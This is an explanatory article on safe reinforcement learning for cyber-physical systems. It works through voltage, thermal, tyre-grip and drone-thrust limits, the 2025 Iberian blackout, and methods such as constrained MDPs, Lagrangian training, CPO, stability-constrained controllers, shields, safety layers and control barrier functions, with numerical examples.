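# Safe reinforcement learning in power grids and other cyber-physical systems

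## What learned controllers do in grids, cars and drones, and what breaks when limits are crossed

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. It first became famous through board games and video games, where a bad move only loses points. Cyber-physical systems are physical equipment that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as power grids, cars and drones, and errors in them can burn out equipment or injure people. Safe reinforcement learning addresses these risks. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, trace its first definition to 2015: learning to maximise expected reward while respecting safety constraints during training, during use, or both.

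### A controller for solar inverters

A feeder carries power from a substation to a few hundred houses, many of which may have solar panels. Each set of panels has an inverter, which turns direct current into the grid's alternating current and can also supply or absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current circuit that flows back and forth between components and averages zero over each cycle. Supplying it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage (*Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption*, a 2005 staff report from FERC, the US energy regulator).

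A learned controller sets the reactive power of all these inverters every five minutes. Its input is the state, which consists of the voltages along the feeder, the output of the panels and the demand of the houses. The action is a list of numbers, one setting per inverter. The policy is the learned rule that turns measurements into actions, now usually a neural network. After each action the controller receives a reward, a single number, which here might be the negative of the energy lost as heat in the wires. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

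Almost all of this training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the voltages each action would produce, rather than on a live feeder. Su and colleagues found that training on real equipment is rare and mostly limited to low-risk settings such as building energy management.

The constraint is a limit that must hold whatever the reward. On the feeder it is a voltage band, say 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (p.u.), or within 5% of the nominal voltage. The voltage rise along the feeder is roughly R·P + X·Q, where P and Q are the real and reactive power that the panels send towards the substation, and R and X are the resistance and reactance of the line. Suppose the substation holds 1.02, R and X are both 0.04, and the panels inject P = 1 at noon. The voltage at the far end then reaches 1.06, which is above the band. The controller can bring it down to 1.044 by having the inverters absorb 0.4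 units of reactive power (Q = −0.4). But the inverters would then have to carry √(1² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08 units, so if their combined rating is 1, the owners lose some solar output.

### Voltage, heat and frequency

Large grids have the same kind of limits, and in Europe they are law. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a transmission system is in its normal state only while voltage, power flows and frequency all stay within set bounds. The annexes set the voltage band for continental Europe's 300 to 400 kV network at 0.90 to 1.05 p.u., which is 360 to 420 kV on a 400 kV line.

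If the voltage is too low, motors and generators overheat. The voltage can also keep falling, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which makes the lines consume more reactive power and lowers the voltage further. If the voltage is too high, it stresses insulation and electronics, and protective devices disconnect equipment to protect it.

To keep a line from overheating, the square of its real power plus the square of its reactive power must stay below the square of its thermal capacity. According to FERC, a line that runs well above capacity for long will sag, possibly into trees, where it short-circuits, or its metal will anneal and lose strength. Heating takes time, though, and European rules accept temporary overloads for a limited period, so a decision every few minutes can be fast enough. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark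 designed with grid operators, uses five-minute steps over a month of operation. Its controller switches lines and reconnects equipment inside substations, or changes the output of power stations.

Frequency moves much faster. It falls when demand exceeds generation. Under European rules, it stays within 0.05 Hz of its 50 Hz set point in ordinary operation. The automatic reserves that arrest a deviation must be fully active within 30 seconds on the continent, so a controller that acts every five minutes is too slow to help. Emergency measures begin at a deviation of 0.8 Hz. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

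### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, an expert panel attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Learned control was not one of them, but the blackout shows in unusual detail what voltage limits protect against.

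In the half hour before the blackout, the grid oscillated twice. The first oscillation, driven by power electronics in southern Spain, stayed mainly within the peninsula. In the second, Iberia swung against eastern Europe. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, but this also raised the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and consumes an amount that grows with the square of its current. When the same power is spread over more lines, each line carries less current, consumes less reactive power and becomes a net producer.

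Spanish wind and solar plants made the rise hard to stop. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that each absorbed reactive power in proportion to its real output, whatever the voltage. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, its absorption disappeared too and the voltage went higher, which disconnected more plants. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for the press, gives the sequence:

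| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The grid had almost no margin to absorb this. Spanish rules let the 400 kV network reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators had protection that acted below the required threshold. Staff had to switch Spain's shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when frequency falls, worked as designed but raised the voltage further because, as Bialek points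 out, those customers had been absorbing reactive power.

The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept the grids synchronised. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. Renewable plants can support the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to.

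The whole cascade fits between two of the inverter controller's decisions, so the controller could have helped only beforehand, by leaving the grid with more margin. A poor policy could have done harm by using up that margin. The controller's task does meet a real need, since the panel wants plants to move from fixed power factors to active voltage control, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). But this need does not justify using a learned controller, because ENTSO-E says the recommended remedies can be deployed with existing technology.

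### Tyre grip, thrust and distance

A car's controller sets steering, throttle and brakes, typically ten to a hundred times a second. It must keep the car's speed, its position in the lane and its gap to the vehicle ahead within limits. Tyre grip imposes another limit, with the same mathematical form as the thermal limit of a power line. The square of the braking acceleration plus the square of the cornering acceleration must stay below (μg)², where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. A car using most of its grip in a bend has little left for braking, and it slides if the controller brakes harder than the remaining grip allows.

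Grip also determines the stopping distance, v²/(2μg). At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), this is about 57 metres on dry asphalt, with μ around 0.8, and about 153 metres on packed snow, with μ around 0.3. A half-second delay before braking adds 15 metres. The safe following distance therefore depends on μ, which the car cannot measure directly until it starts to slip. If the car misjudges μ and follows too closely, it can collide within a second or two.

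A drone's maneuvers are limited by its thrust. The controller sets the rotor speeds, usually hundreds of times a second, while a slower, higher-level loop makes decisions about the path. Part of the thrust has to hold the drone up, and only the rest can change its course. If the maximum thrust is r times the weight, the largest sideways acceleration without losing height is g√(r² − 1). For r = 2 that is 1.73g. A payload that cuts r to 1.2 reduces it to 0.66g.

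Stopping distance determines how far apart the drones in a swarm must fly. Two drones approaching head-on, each at 10 metres per second, need about 6 metres between them to stop in the lighter case and about 15 in the heavier one, not counting delay or the time it takes to tilt. A swarm of 100 has 4,950 pairs to keep apart. Each drone also blows air down onto any drone below it, so the vertical gap has to be larger than the drones' size suggests. Unlike a car, a drone cannot pull over, and after a collision it falls onto whatever is below.

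### The safeguards already in place

Engineers deploy learned controllers on systems that have separate protections. The protections closest to the equipment are relays, which measure current or voltage and, when the reading crosses a threshold, trigger a breaker that disconnects the line or machine. A relay acts regardless of any controller's commands. It protects the individual device, and the Iberian cascade consisted largely of protective devices disconnecting equipment one after another.

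Feedback control corrects an error in proportion to its size. In a conventional power station, an automatic voltage regulator does this by continuously adjusting the current in the generator's rotor. Cruise control and the levelling of a drone work the same way. In model predictive control, a computer uses a model of the system to find the best series of actions over the next several steps, subject to set limits. It applies the first action, then solves the problem again from new measurements.

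Grid operators also run the system so that it would survive the loss of any one component, called an N-1 contingency. This costs money every day, because lines carry less than they could. Cars have automatic emergency braking, which overrides the throttle when a collision looks imminent.

### Why use learning, and why a penalty is not a constraint

The case for RL rests on problems that older methods handle badly or slowly. Marchesini and colleagues give the example of a substation where four lines, two generators and a load meet, which has 55 possible switching actions. The number grows exponentially with the amount of equipment, and a single substation in the larger test grids can have over 65,000 configurations. No tractable method finds the best arrangement at scale, so operators rely on what has worked before. A trained neural network does its heavy computation in advance and then produces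 an answer almost at once. It can also learn from data where nobody has a good model, which is common on feeders full of rooftop solar. These advantages don't necessarily make it better than a well-tuned conventional controller where a good model exists, so the two have to be compared case by case.

The obvious way to teach such a network about limits is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it crosses one, but a policy can still earn more by crossing limits than by respecting them. Running a feeder near its upper voltage limit can cut losses, because the same power then needs less current. Suppose this earns one extra unit of reward in each of the day's 288 five-minute steps, and the penalty for a violation is 100. A policy that crosses the limit once a day then earns 188 more units per day than a cautious one. With a penalty of 1,000, it still earns more if it crosses the limit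 less often than about once every three and a half days. Discounting weakens the deterrent further, because with γ = 0.99 a penalty one day away counts for about 6% as much as an immediate one.

Penalties can also fail in other ways. The reward in *RL2Grid* includes a term that sums the spare capacity of all lines, with negative values for overloaded ones, so as described, ample room on several lines can outweigh an overload on another. (The benchmark also has versions with separate constraints.) A more basic problem is that the policy learns about a penalty only from violations in training, and the penalty is no longer applied once training ends. The network then computes an action from the measurements, and nothing in that computation prevents the action from being unsafe.

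Su and colleagues therefore class penalties among the methods that encourage compliance without guaranteeing it. They add that most grid limits must hold at every instant. A feeder that spent half the day at 1.10 p.u. and half at 0.90 would average 1.00, so a limit on the average would do little to protect it. The standard model in safe RL, the constrained Markov decision process, at least separates the limit from the reward and gives it its own budget.

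### Five kinds of evidence

Whether a controller does keep its limits is a separate matter, and the evidence comes in five kinds, at different distances from real use.

A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tested. For the inverter controller, it might show that the voltage never leaves the band, provided that R and X are correct and demand stays within a stated range. If the real feeder differs from the model, the guarantee may not hold.

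Simulation can run a year of weather in hours and cut any line without doing harm, so it is the natural place to look for failures. But it cannot reveal effects that its builders left out. In Iberia, small rooftop systems disconnected because of high voltage, and grid operators could not observe them. The panel never established a cause for some of the lost generation because it lacked data. A simulator built from the operators' own records would probably have missed these losses.

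Laboratory hardware tests include real delays, noisy sensors and the quirks of actual inverters or motors, but the rigs are small and the experimenters choose the disturbances.

In a field trial, the controller runs on a working feeder or a public road, with real customers or traffic and usually with someone ready to take over. The trial covers only the conditions that occur, so a trial during a mild spring without a fault does not show what the controller would do in a heatwave with a line out.

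Routine operation gives the longest record under the least artificial conditions. The value of that record depends on control authority, which is how directly the controller acts. It may advise a person, change set points, or drive actuators. If a controller advised an operator for ten years and the operator rejected its bad suggestions, the good results are evidence about the operator and the software together, not the software alone.

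## Building limits into training and into the controller itself

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the controller receives two numbers after each action, a reward and a cost. On the feeder of solar inverters, the cost could be 1 if any voltage is outside the band and 0 if all are inside it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Write J(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected discounted cost, which is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …. The task is then to

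maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Each limit can have its own cost and budget, so spare capacity on one line cannot make up for a voltage violation elsewhere. The size of the budget depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a policy that violates in 1% of its steps has a discounted cost of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so d = 1 allows violations about 1% of the time.

### Limits on totals, on probabilities and on every step

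The CMDP budget is a cumulative constraint, which limits the expected total cost or the average cost over a period. Su and colleagues distinguish it from two other types. A probabilistic constraint requires the total cost to stay under a threshold with at least a stated probability. An instantaneous constraint has no budget and must hold at every step.

Suppose a day has 288 five-minute steps and the budget is an average of 2.88 violating steps a day. One policy breaks the voltage limit in three steps on 88 days out of 100 and in two steps on the other 12. Another keeps every voltage within the limit for 99 days and violates it at every step of the hundredth. Both policies meet the budget exactly, with 288 violations in 100 days, so an algorithm that tracks only the average does not distinguish between them. The second is worse for customers, because a quarter of an hour of slightly high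 voltage may pass unnoticed, whereas a whole day of it puts far more stress on their equipment.

If one policy breaks a limit on up to three steps a day, and another has no violations on 99 days in 100 but many on the remaining day, a probabilistic constraint can separate them only if its threshold is high enough. Requiring at most three violating steps a day with 99% probability allows both policies, while raising the probability to 99.5% excludes the second. Requiring every step to stay within the limit excludes both.

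A cost of 0 or 1 also doesn't reflect how far the voltage is outside its limits. Su and colleagues describe a controller whose cost adds up max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0) over the feeder, so a voltage of 1.10 p.u. adds five times as much as 1.06 p.u. This cost is better, but its average can still be low when one day has severe violations.

Most grid limits must hold at every step, including voltage bounds, line flows, generator capacity and battery charge limits. Cumulative constraints suit exceptions such as brief overloads that a line can tolerate. Some researchers still relax every-step limits into cumulative ones because cumulative limits are easier to train with.

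The range of situations included in the average also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) applied constrained optimisation to a controller that sheds load to recover the voltage in an emergency. If a designer averaged such a controller's constraint violations over ordinary days as well, the controller could fail in most emergencies and still stay within its limit.

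### Lagrangian methods

A common way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on violations and let the price adjust itself. The objective becomes

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy, usually in a simulator, and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate C(π), and estimate which change in the network's weights would raise J(π) − λC(π).
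3. Move the weights a small distance in that direction.
4. Update the price to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.

The penalty weight on constraint violations rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. This avoids having to guess a fixed penalty, but the weight can overshoot.

Suppose that each violating step earns one extra unit of reward, that a policy which ignores the limit violates it 50 times a day, and that η is 0.01. For simplicity, suppose also that violations are counted per day without discounting and that the policy adjusts fully to each new penalty. Starting from zero, the penalty reaches 3 × 0.01 × (50 − 2.88) ≈ 1.41 after three rounds. It now exceeds the reward for a violation, so the policy stops violating the limit. The penalty then falls by 0.0288 a round and drops below 1 after 15 rounds, when the violations return. In the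 long run, about one round in 17 has 50 violations a day, for an average of 2.88. Training as a whole therefore meets the budget, but each individual policy has either 50 violations a day or none. If training stops in a round with violations, the finished policy will break the limit 50 times a day.

Real networks change gradually, so the swings are usually less extreme than this. Still, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also describes multiplier updates as unstable in practice.

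Setting the budget d to zero would in principle recover an every-step limit, because non-negative costs can average zero only if violations (almost) never happen. However, C(π) − d is then never negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Hao and colleagues also point out that as violations become rare, the policy has very little data from which to learn to avoid them.

Lagrangian methods therefore provide no safety guarantee during training. The finished policy's expected cost is within the budget if training converged and the estimate of C(π) is accurate. Su and colleagues put these methods in the same class as penalties.

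### Constrained policy optimisation

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017 to keep the policy close to its budget at every update. The difficulty is that nobody knows what a new policy will cost until it runs. CPO predicts this from the old policy's data, using the cost advantage A(s, a). This is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

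C(π_old) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

The expectation averages over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the prediction is slightly wrong. CPO limits this error by keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, at or below a small number δ.

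Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is then at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess over the budget is about 1,400ε. But a policy that violates at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. To keep the excess below 1, the budget that allows violations 1% of the time, ε would have to be below 0.0007.

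The proof also assumes that each update solves its constrained problem exactly and uses the true advantages. In practice, the software uses simpler approximations of the objective and constraints, and estimates the advantages from a limited number of runs. Sometimes no nearby policy meets the budget, for instance when training starts from random weights. The algorithm then takes a step that only reduces the cost. In theory, the guarantee covers every update, with some slack, but the algorithms people run fall short of it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites CPO among the methods that are safe only once they converge and may violate constraints while learning.

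A cost that counts only actual violations also gives no warning before one happens. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on dry asphalt, 40 metres behind a stationary lorry, has not broken any limit yet, but it needs 57 metres to stop. Hao and colleagues replace the cost with a learned risk score that accounts for such states. In its simplest form, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy first breaks a limit, or 0 if the policy never does. With γ = 0.99, a violation ten steps away gives a score of about 0.90.

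The algorithm by Hao and colleagues combines a change in weights that would raise the reward with one that would lower the risk. When the two conflict, it first removes the conflicting part of each. They prove that every such update improves both reward and risk, and that the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk in a finite number of updates. The proof requires a step size below a certain bound and exact gradients, which sampled data never provide. Even under those conditions, it shows that risk falls during training but does not rule out violations in the meantime.

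### Learning without leaving the safe region

With all of these methods, the policy learns the consequences of violating limits by violating them, which is harmless in a simulator. Safe exploration is the alternative for training on a real feeder. It starts from a policy already known to be safe and tries new behaviour only once there is enough data to conclude that it is safe too.

The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues needs, in advance, an approximate model of the system and a bound on the model's error. It also requires that at least one policy stay within the budget, with some margin, in every system the bound allows. Without such assumptions, nobody could certify even the first action as safe.

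The algorithm models the unknown parts of the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, and draws many candidate versions of the system from it. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets a slightly tightened budget in every candidate. The policy must also pass through enough states with wide error bars to yield new information. The controller runs this policy, the new data narrow the error bars, and more policies become acceptable. Learning stops when no acceptable policy would be informative. Checking every candidate seems to matter, since a version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both small simulated tasks where the team tried it.

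The guarantee covers both training and the finished policy. With a high probability that the user sets in advance, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. But because the budget limits only the expected cost, a policy with one disastrous day in a hundred could stay within it if each episode lasts a day and the disasters come at random.

Safety during learning requires a lot of data. The theorem's bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the inverse square of the accepted shortfall in reward, so halving the shortfall at least quadruples the bound. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable contributes 1.5 to the exponent in the theorem's formula and the user accepts a 5% chance that no candidate is close to the real system. Two variables then require 59 candidates, and twenty require about 32 trillion.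 Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof no longer applies with fewer candidates. The proof also does not cover the version they built for a small race car, which uses a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process.

The algorithm tightens the budget by an amount that grows with the square of the episode's length. For a day of 288 steps, the square is about 83,000, so the candidates must match the real system extremely closely for any budget to remain. The method also assumes that someone resets the system after each episode, which isn't possible on a feeder that is serving customers. Finally, the algorithm may never reach the best policy, because it stays where it is if every path from the starting policy to a better one passes through unsafe policies.

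### Voltage controllers that are stable by design

For grids, the most specific guarantees come from restricting the shape of the neural network so that training cannot produce an unstable policy. For example, suppose a single inverter corrects its reactive power at each step, absorbing an extra k·e units when the voltage is too high by e. With line reactance X, the next error is (1 − kX)e, which is smaller in size than e only if k lies between 0 and 2/X. For the feeder with X = 0.04, k must be below 50. At k = 40, an error of 0.010 becomes −0.006, then 0.0036, and keeps shrinking. At k = 60, it becomes −0.014, then 0.0196, and keeps growing. When k is in the allowed range, e² falls at every step, so it is a simple Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that a system settles.

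Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, prove stability conditions for a feeder with many inverters, each of which measures only its own voltage. Each inverter's correction must be zero at the reference voltage and increase with the voltage, so that its reactive power output falls as the voltage rises. The slope of the correction must also stay below a limit kᵢ. To prevent the inverters from jointly overshooting, the matrix 2X⁻¹ − K must be positive definite. K is a diagonal matrix of the limits kᵢ, and X is a matrix that describes how reactive power at each bus, or connection point, affects voltages across the feeder.

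The limits can differ between buses. In the paper's small example with two controlled buses, a common limit is about 2.0. Choosing the limits separately to maximize their product allows about 7.3 at one bus and 1.5 at the other, which gives training a wider choice of policies.

The network that meets these conditions is a sum of hinge functions, each zero up to some voltage and linear above it. The slope at any voltage is the sum of the weights of the hinges active there. If training keeps each of these sums between 0 and kᵢ, the response is increasing and its slope is bounded, whatever else the network learns.

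Cui and colleagues assume a linear grid model without line losses, a known reactance matrix, and real power that stays constant while the voltage settles. Their result is also local, meaning it holds for voltages that start close enough to the reference.

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, do not need to know the reactances. They treat the inverters as acting continuously, each changing its reactive power at a rate u that is zero while the voltage is inside the band and strictly decreases as the voltage rises outside it. Their Lyapunov function simplifies to ½uᵀXu, which measures roughly how much the inverters are still correcting. It changes at the rate (Xu)ᵀG(Xu), where G is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the inverters' responses. These slopes are negative outside the band, so the function decreases as long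 as any voltage is outside. The argument needs X only to be positive definite, which is true of any tree-shaped feeder whose lines have positive resistance and reactance.

Real inverters act in discrete steps, and Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) show in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* that this brings back the slope limit. The response can fall no more steeply than (2/ΔT)X⁻¹ allows, where ΔT is the time between steps. They argue that typical inverters meet this condition in most cases because they sample thousands of times a second. The argument does not apply to a controller that acts every five minutes. Its limit is 300,000 times tighter than for one that acts every millisecond, so its designer would need to know X.

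Every policy that the network can represent meets the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee covers training as well as the finished policy. The theorem does not cover the random noise that many RL algorithms add to actions to explore, but the training procedure of Feng and colleagues applies the policy's own action without added noise. The theorem guarantees only that the voltage eventually returns to the band. The voltage may still leave the band, and there is no deadline for its return. The proof also assumes that sunshine and demand stay fixed in the meantime.

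The theorem assumes that the inverters have unlimited reactive power, which is the assumption most likely to fail. On the example feeder at noon, the panels already use the inverters' whole rating, so no response curve can return the voltage to the band unless the owners give up some solar output, which the theorem does not model. Feng and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers only buses with a controller, so a house without one could stay outside the band.

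The restriction also makes the policy less flexible. Feng and colleagues simulated 500 disturbances on each of three test feeders. The restricted policy always restored the voltage, while an ordinary RL policy failed in 57% to 66% of cases. When the ordinary policy succeeded, it was faster, taking about 6 steps on one feeder against an average of 13 for the restricted policy. Part of this gap may exist because the cases in which the ordinary policy succeeded were probably easier.

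### The same idea for frequency

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, prove a similar result for inverters that adjust real power when the frequency deviates. At each bus,

M·dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − (net power leaving over the lines),

where ω is the frequency deviation, M the inertia, p the net power injected, D the natural damping and u the learned response. If u is zero at zero deviation and increases with ω, it acts as extra damping, and the grid settles to a single steady state exponentially fast. Neither the layout of the grid nor the values of its parameters affect the result, so an operator can switch lines without invalidating the proof, as long as a steady state still exists. As in the voltage designs, the guarantee covers every policy that the restricted network can represent, both during and after training.

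The theorem assumes lossless lines, a simplified generator model, and voltages fixed at 1 p.u. Because of the fixed voltages, it would not have applied to the collapse in Spain on 28 April 2025, which was driven by rising voltage. The theorem also requires the phase angles at the two ends of each line to differ by less than 90 degrees. It states that the grid recovers from any starting point in this range, whatever the initial frequencies. This claim looks too strong, because a large enough difference in frequency between two generators could carry their angles past 90 degrees before they settle. The proof shows that the Lyapunov function decreases only inside the range.

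All these proofs depend on someone finding a Lyapunov function by hand, which is possible here because the simplified grid equations have a convenient structure. For other systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function. According to Feng and colleagues, they add the stability conditions as a penalty during training and verify them afterwards. The policy therefore has no stability guarantee while it is learning, and has one afterwards only if the verification succeeds.

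In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) list as an open problem whether Lyapunov and barrier certificates remain valid despite neural networks' approximation errors and under distribution shift, when a controller faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. They think the main obstacle to wider use is applying the methods to systems that have many variables or that operators can measure only in part. A feeder with hundreds of houses and few voltage sensors has both of these problems.

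## Checking and correcting each action while the controller runs

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment. At every step, it checks the policy's proposed action against the limits, then passes it on, adjusts it or replaces it. The guarantee depends on the filter, so the policy can be any neural network, even one that nobody could verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the policy.

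The filter has to account for future states as well as the current one, because a car can be within every limit but already too close to a stationary lorry to stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the safe set, a usually smaller set that the controller can keep the system inside forever. Filters differ in how their designers find the safe set and in what happens when the system reaches its edge.

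### Shields

A shield is a set of rules, computed before training, that forbids certain actions in certain states. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to RL in 2018. The computation needs a finite model of the system, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and every state each action might lead to. The computation first removes the states that break a limit. Then it removes any state in which every action might lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a removed state.

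Suppose a battery must never run empty. The houses draw zero or one unit of charge per step, and the charger adds one unit per step but needs a step to start. With one unit left and the charger off, the battery may be empty before the charger delivers anything, so the computation removes that state. With two units left and the charger off, leaving it off might lead to the removed state, so the shield permits only starting the charger.

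The weakness of shields is the size of the model they need. Ten batteries with ten charge levels each have ten billion combined states. To reduce this size in systems with many controllers, Kushwaha and Biron describe giving each subset of controllers its own smaller shield. Su and colleagues write that designers need detailed knowledge of the system to work out which actions are safe, and that this limits the use of shields on complex or uncertain grids.

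### Safety layers and the nearest safe action

Reactive power and acceleration vary continuously, so a table cannot list every setting. A safety layer instead moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. If the policy proposes action u in state x, the layer finds the action ũ that solves

minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

where ‖ũ − u‖ is the distance between the two actions and s is positive when an action is unsafe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume that the set of permitted actions is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. There is then exactly one nearest action. If the proposal is already safe, the layer leaves it unchanged.

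Suppose a long feeder reaches 1.06 p.u. at noon without correction and the limit is 1.05. In the filter's model, one unit of reactive power moves the voltage by 0.10. The policy proposes −0.05, meaning the inverter absorbs 0.05 units. The predicted voltage is 1.06 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.055, which is too high. The nearest action that brings it down to 1.05 is −0.10, so the filter sends that instead.

With several inverters, the projection splits the correction among them in proportion to their influence on the voltage. If a second inverter moves the same voltage by 0.05 per unit and the predicted excess is again 0.005, the first absorbs an extra 0.04 units and the second an extra 0.02. In general, the correction is the excess divided by gᵀg, times g, where g is the list of sensitivities. This formula works when only one limit binds. The safety layer that Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018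 makes that assumption and uses a neural network to estimate g from data. When several limits bind at once, the filter has to solve the full problem numerically.

The correction depends on an accurate sensitivity estimate. If the feeder's true sensitivity is 0.07 rather than 0.10, an action of −0.10 leaves the voltage at 1.053, above the limit, even though the filter worked as designed. A filter that allows for a sensitivity as low as 0.07 must command −0.01/0.07 = −0.143. If the true sensitivity is 0.10, that larger action lowers the voltage to about 1.046, and the inverter absorbs 43% more reactive power than necessary.

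New measurements also help, because a filter that starts from the latest measured voltage can correct again for the remaining excess of 0.003. With the wrong sensitivity, each correction removes 70% of what is left, so the excess falls to 0.0009 and then to 0.0003. If the controller acts every five minutes, the voltage still stays above the limit for several steps.

### Control barrier functions

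Voltage follows the inverter's setting almost at once, but a drone flying towards a wall has to start braking well before it gets there. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and a its strongest braking, and suppose it must stay at least 0.5 metres away. Define

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a).

Here h is the distance left after the drone brakes to a stop. At a distance of 3 metres, a speed of 4 m/s and braking of 4 m/s², h = 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 metres. The drone is safe as long as h is not negative.

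A control barrier function is a function like h for which, in every safe state, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. That last requirement comes from Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues cite. For smooth systems, h staying level or rising wherever it equals zero is both necessary and sufficient for the system to remain in the safe set.

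If u is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, dh/dt equals −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(κh/v − 1).

With κ = 2 per second, the drone in the example must already brake at 3 m/s² or harder, whereas with κ = 10 it may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At h = 0 the condition requires full braking whatever κ is. A larger κ therefore makes the filter intervene later and more forcefully. Among the accelerations that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. The condition is linear in u, as it is for many vehicles and machines, so finding that acceleration is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

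The calculation assumes that braking starts immediately. If sensing, computing and the motors together take 0.15 seconds, the drone covers another 0.6 metres at 4 metres per second. The true margin is then −0.1 metres, and the drone stops 0.4 metres from the wall. The designer can fix this by also subtracting v times the delay in the formula for h. At 3 metres from the wall, this lowers the highest speed the filter allows from 4.47 to 3.91 metres per second.

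### Reachability and predictive filters

For the drone, simple algebra gives h. For more complicated systems, designers can compute a suitable function by reachability analysis. It assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

V(x) = min{m(x), max over u of V(x′)},

where m(x) is the present margin to the limit and x′ is the next state, or the worst possible next state if there are disturbances. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set that exists, so a filter based on V never has to block an action that is actually safe.

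The usual way to solve this equation is on a grid of states, which grows very fast as variables are added. With 50 points per variable, six variables give about 16 billion grid points. The twelve variables that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion give about 2 × 10²⁰ points. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the method does not scale beyond six continuous variables.

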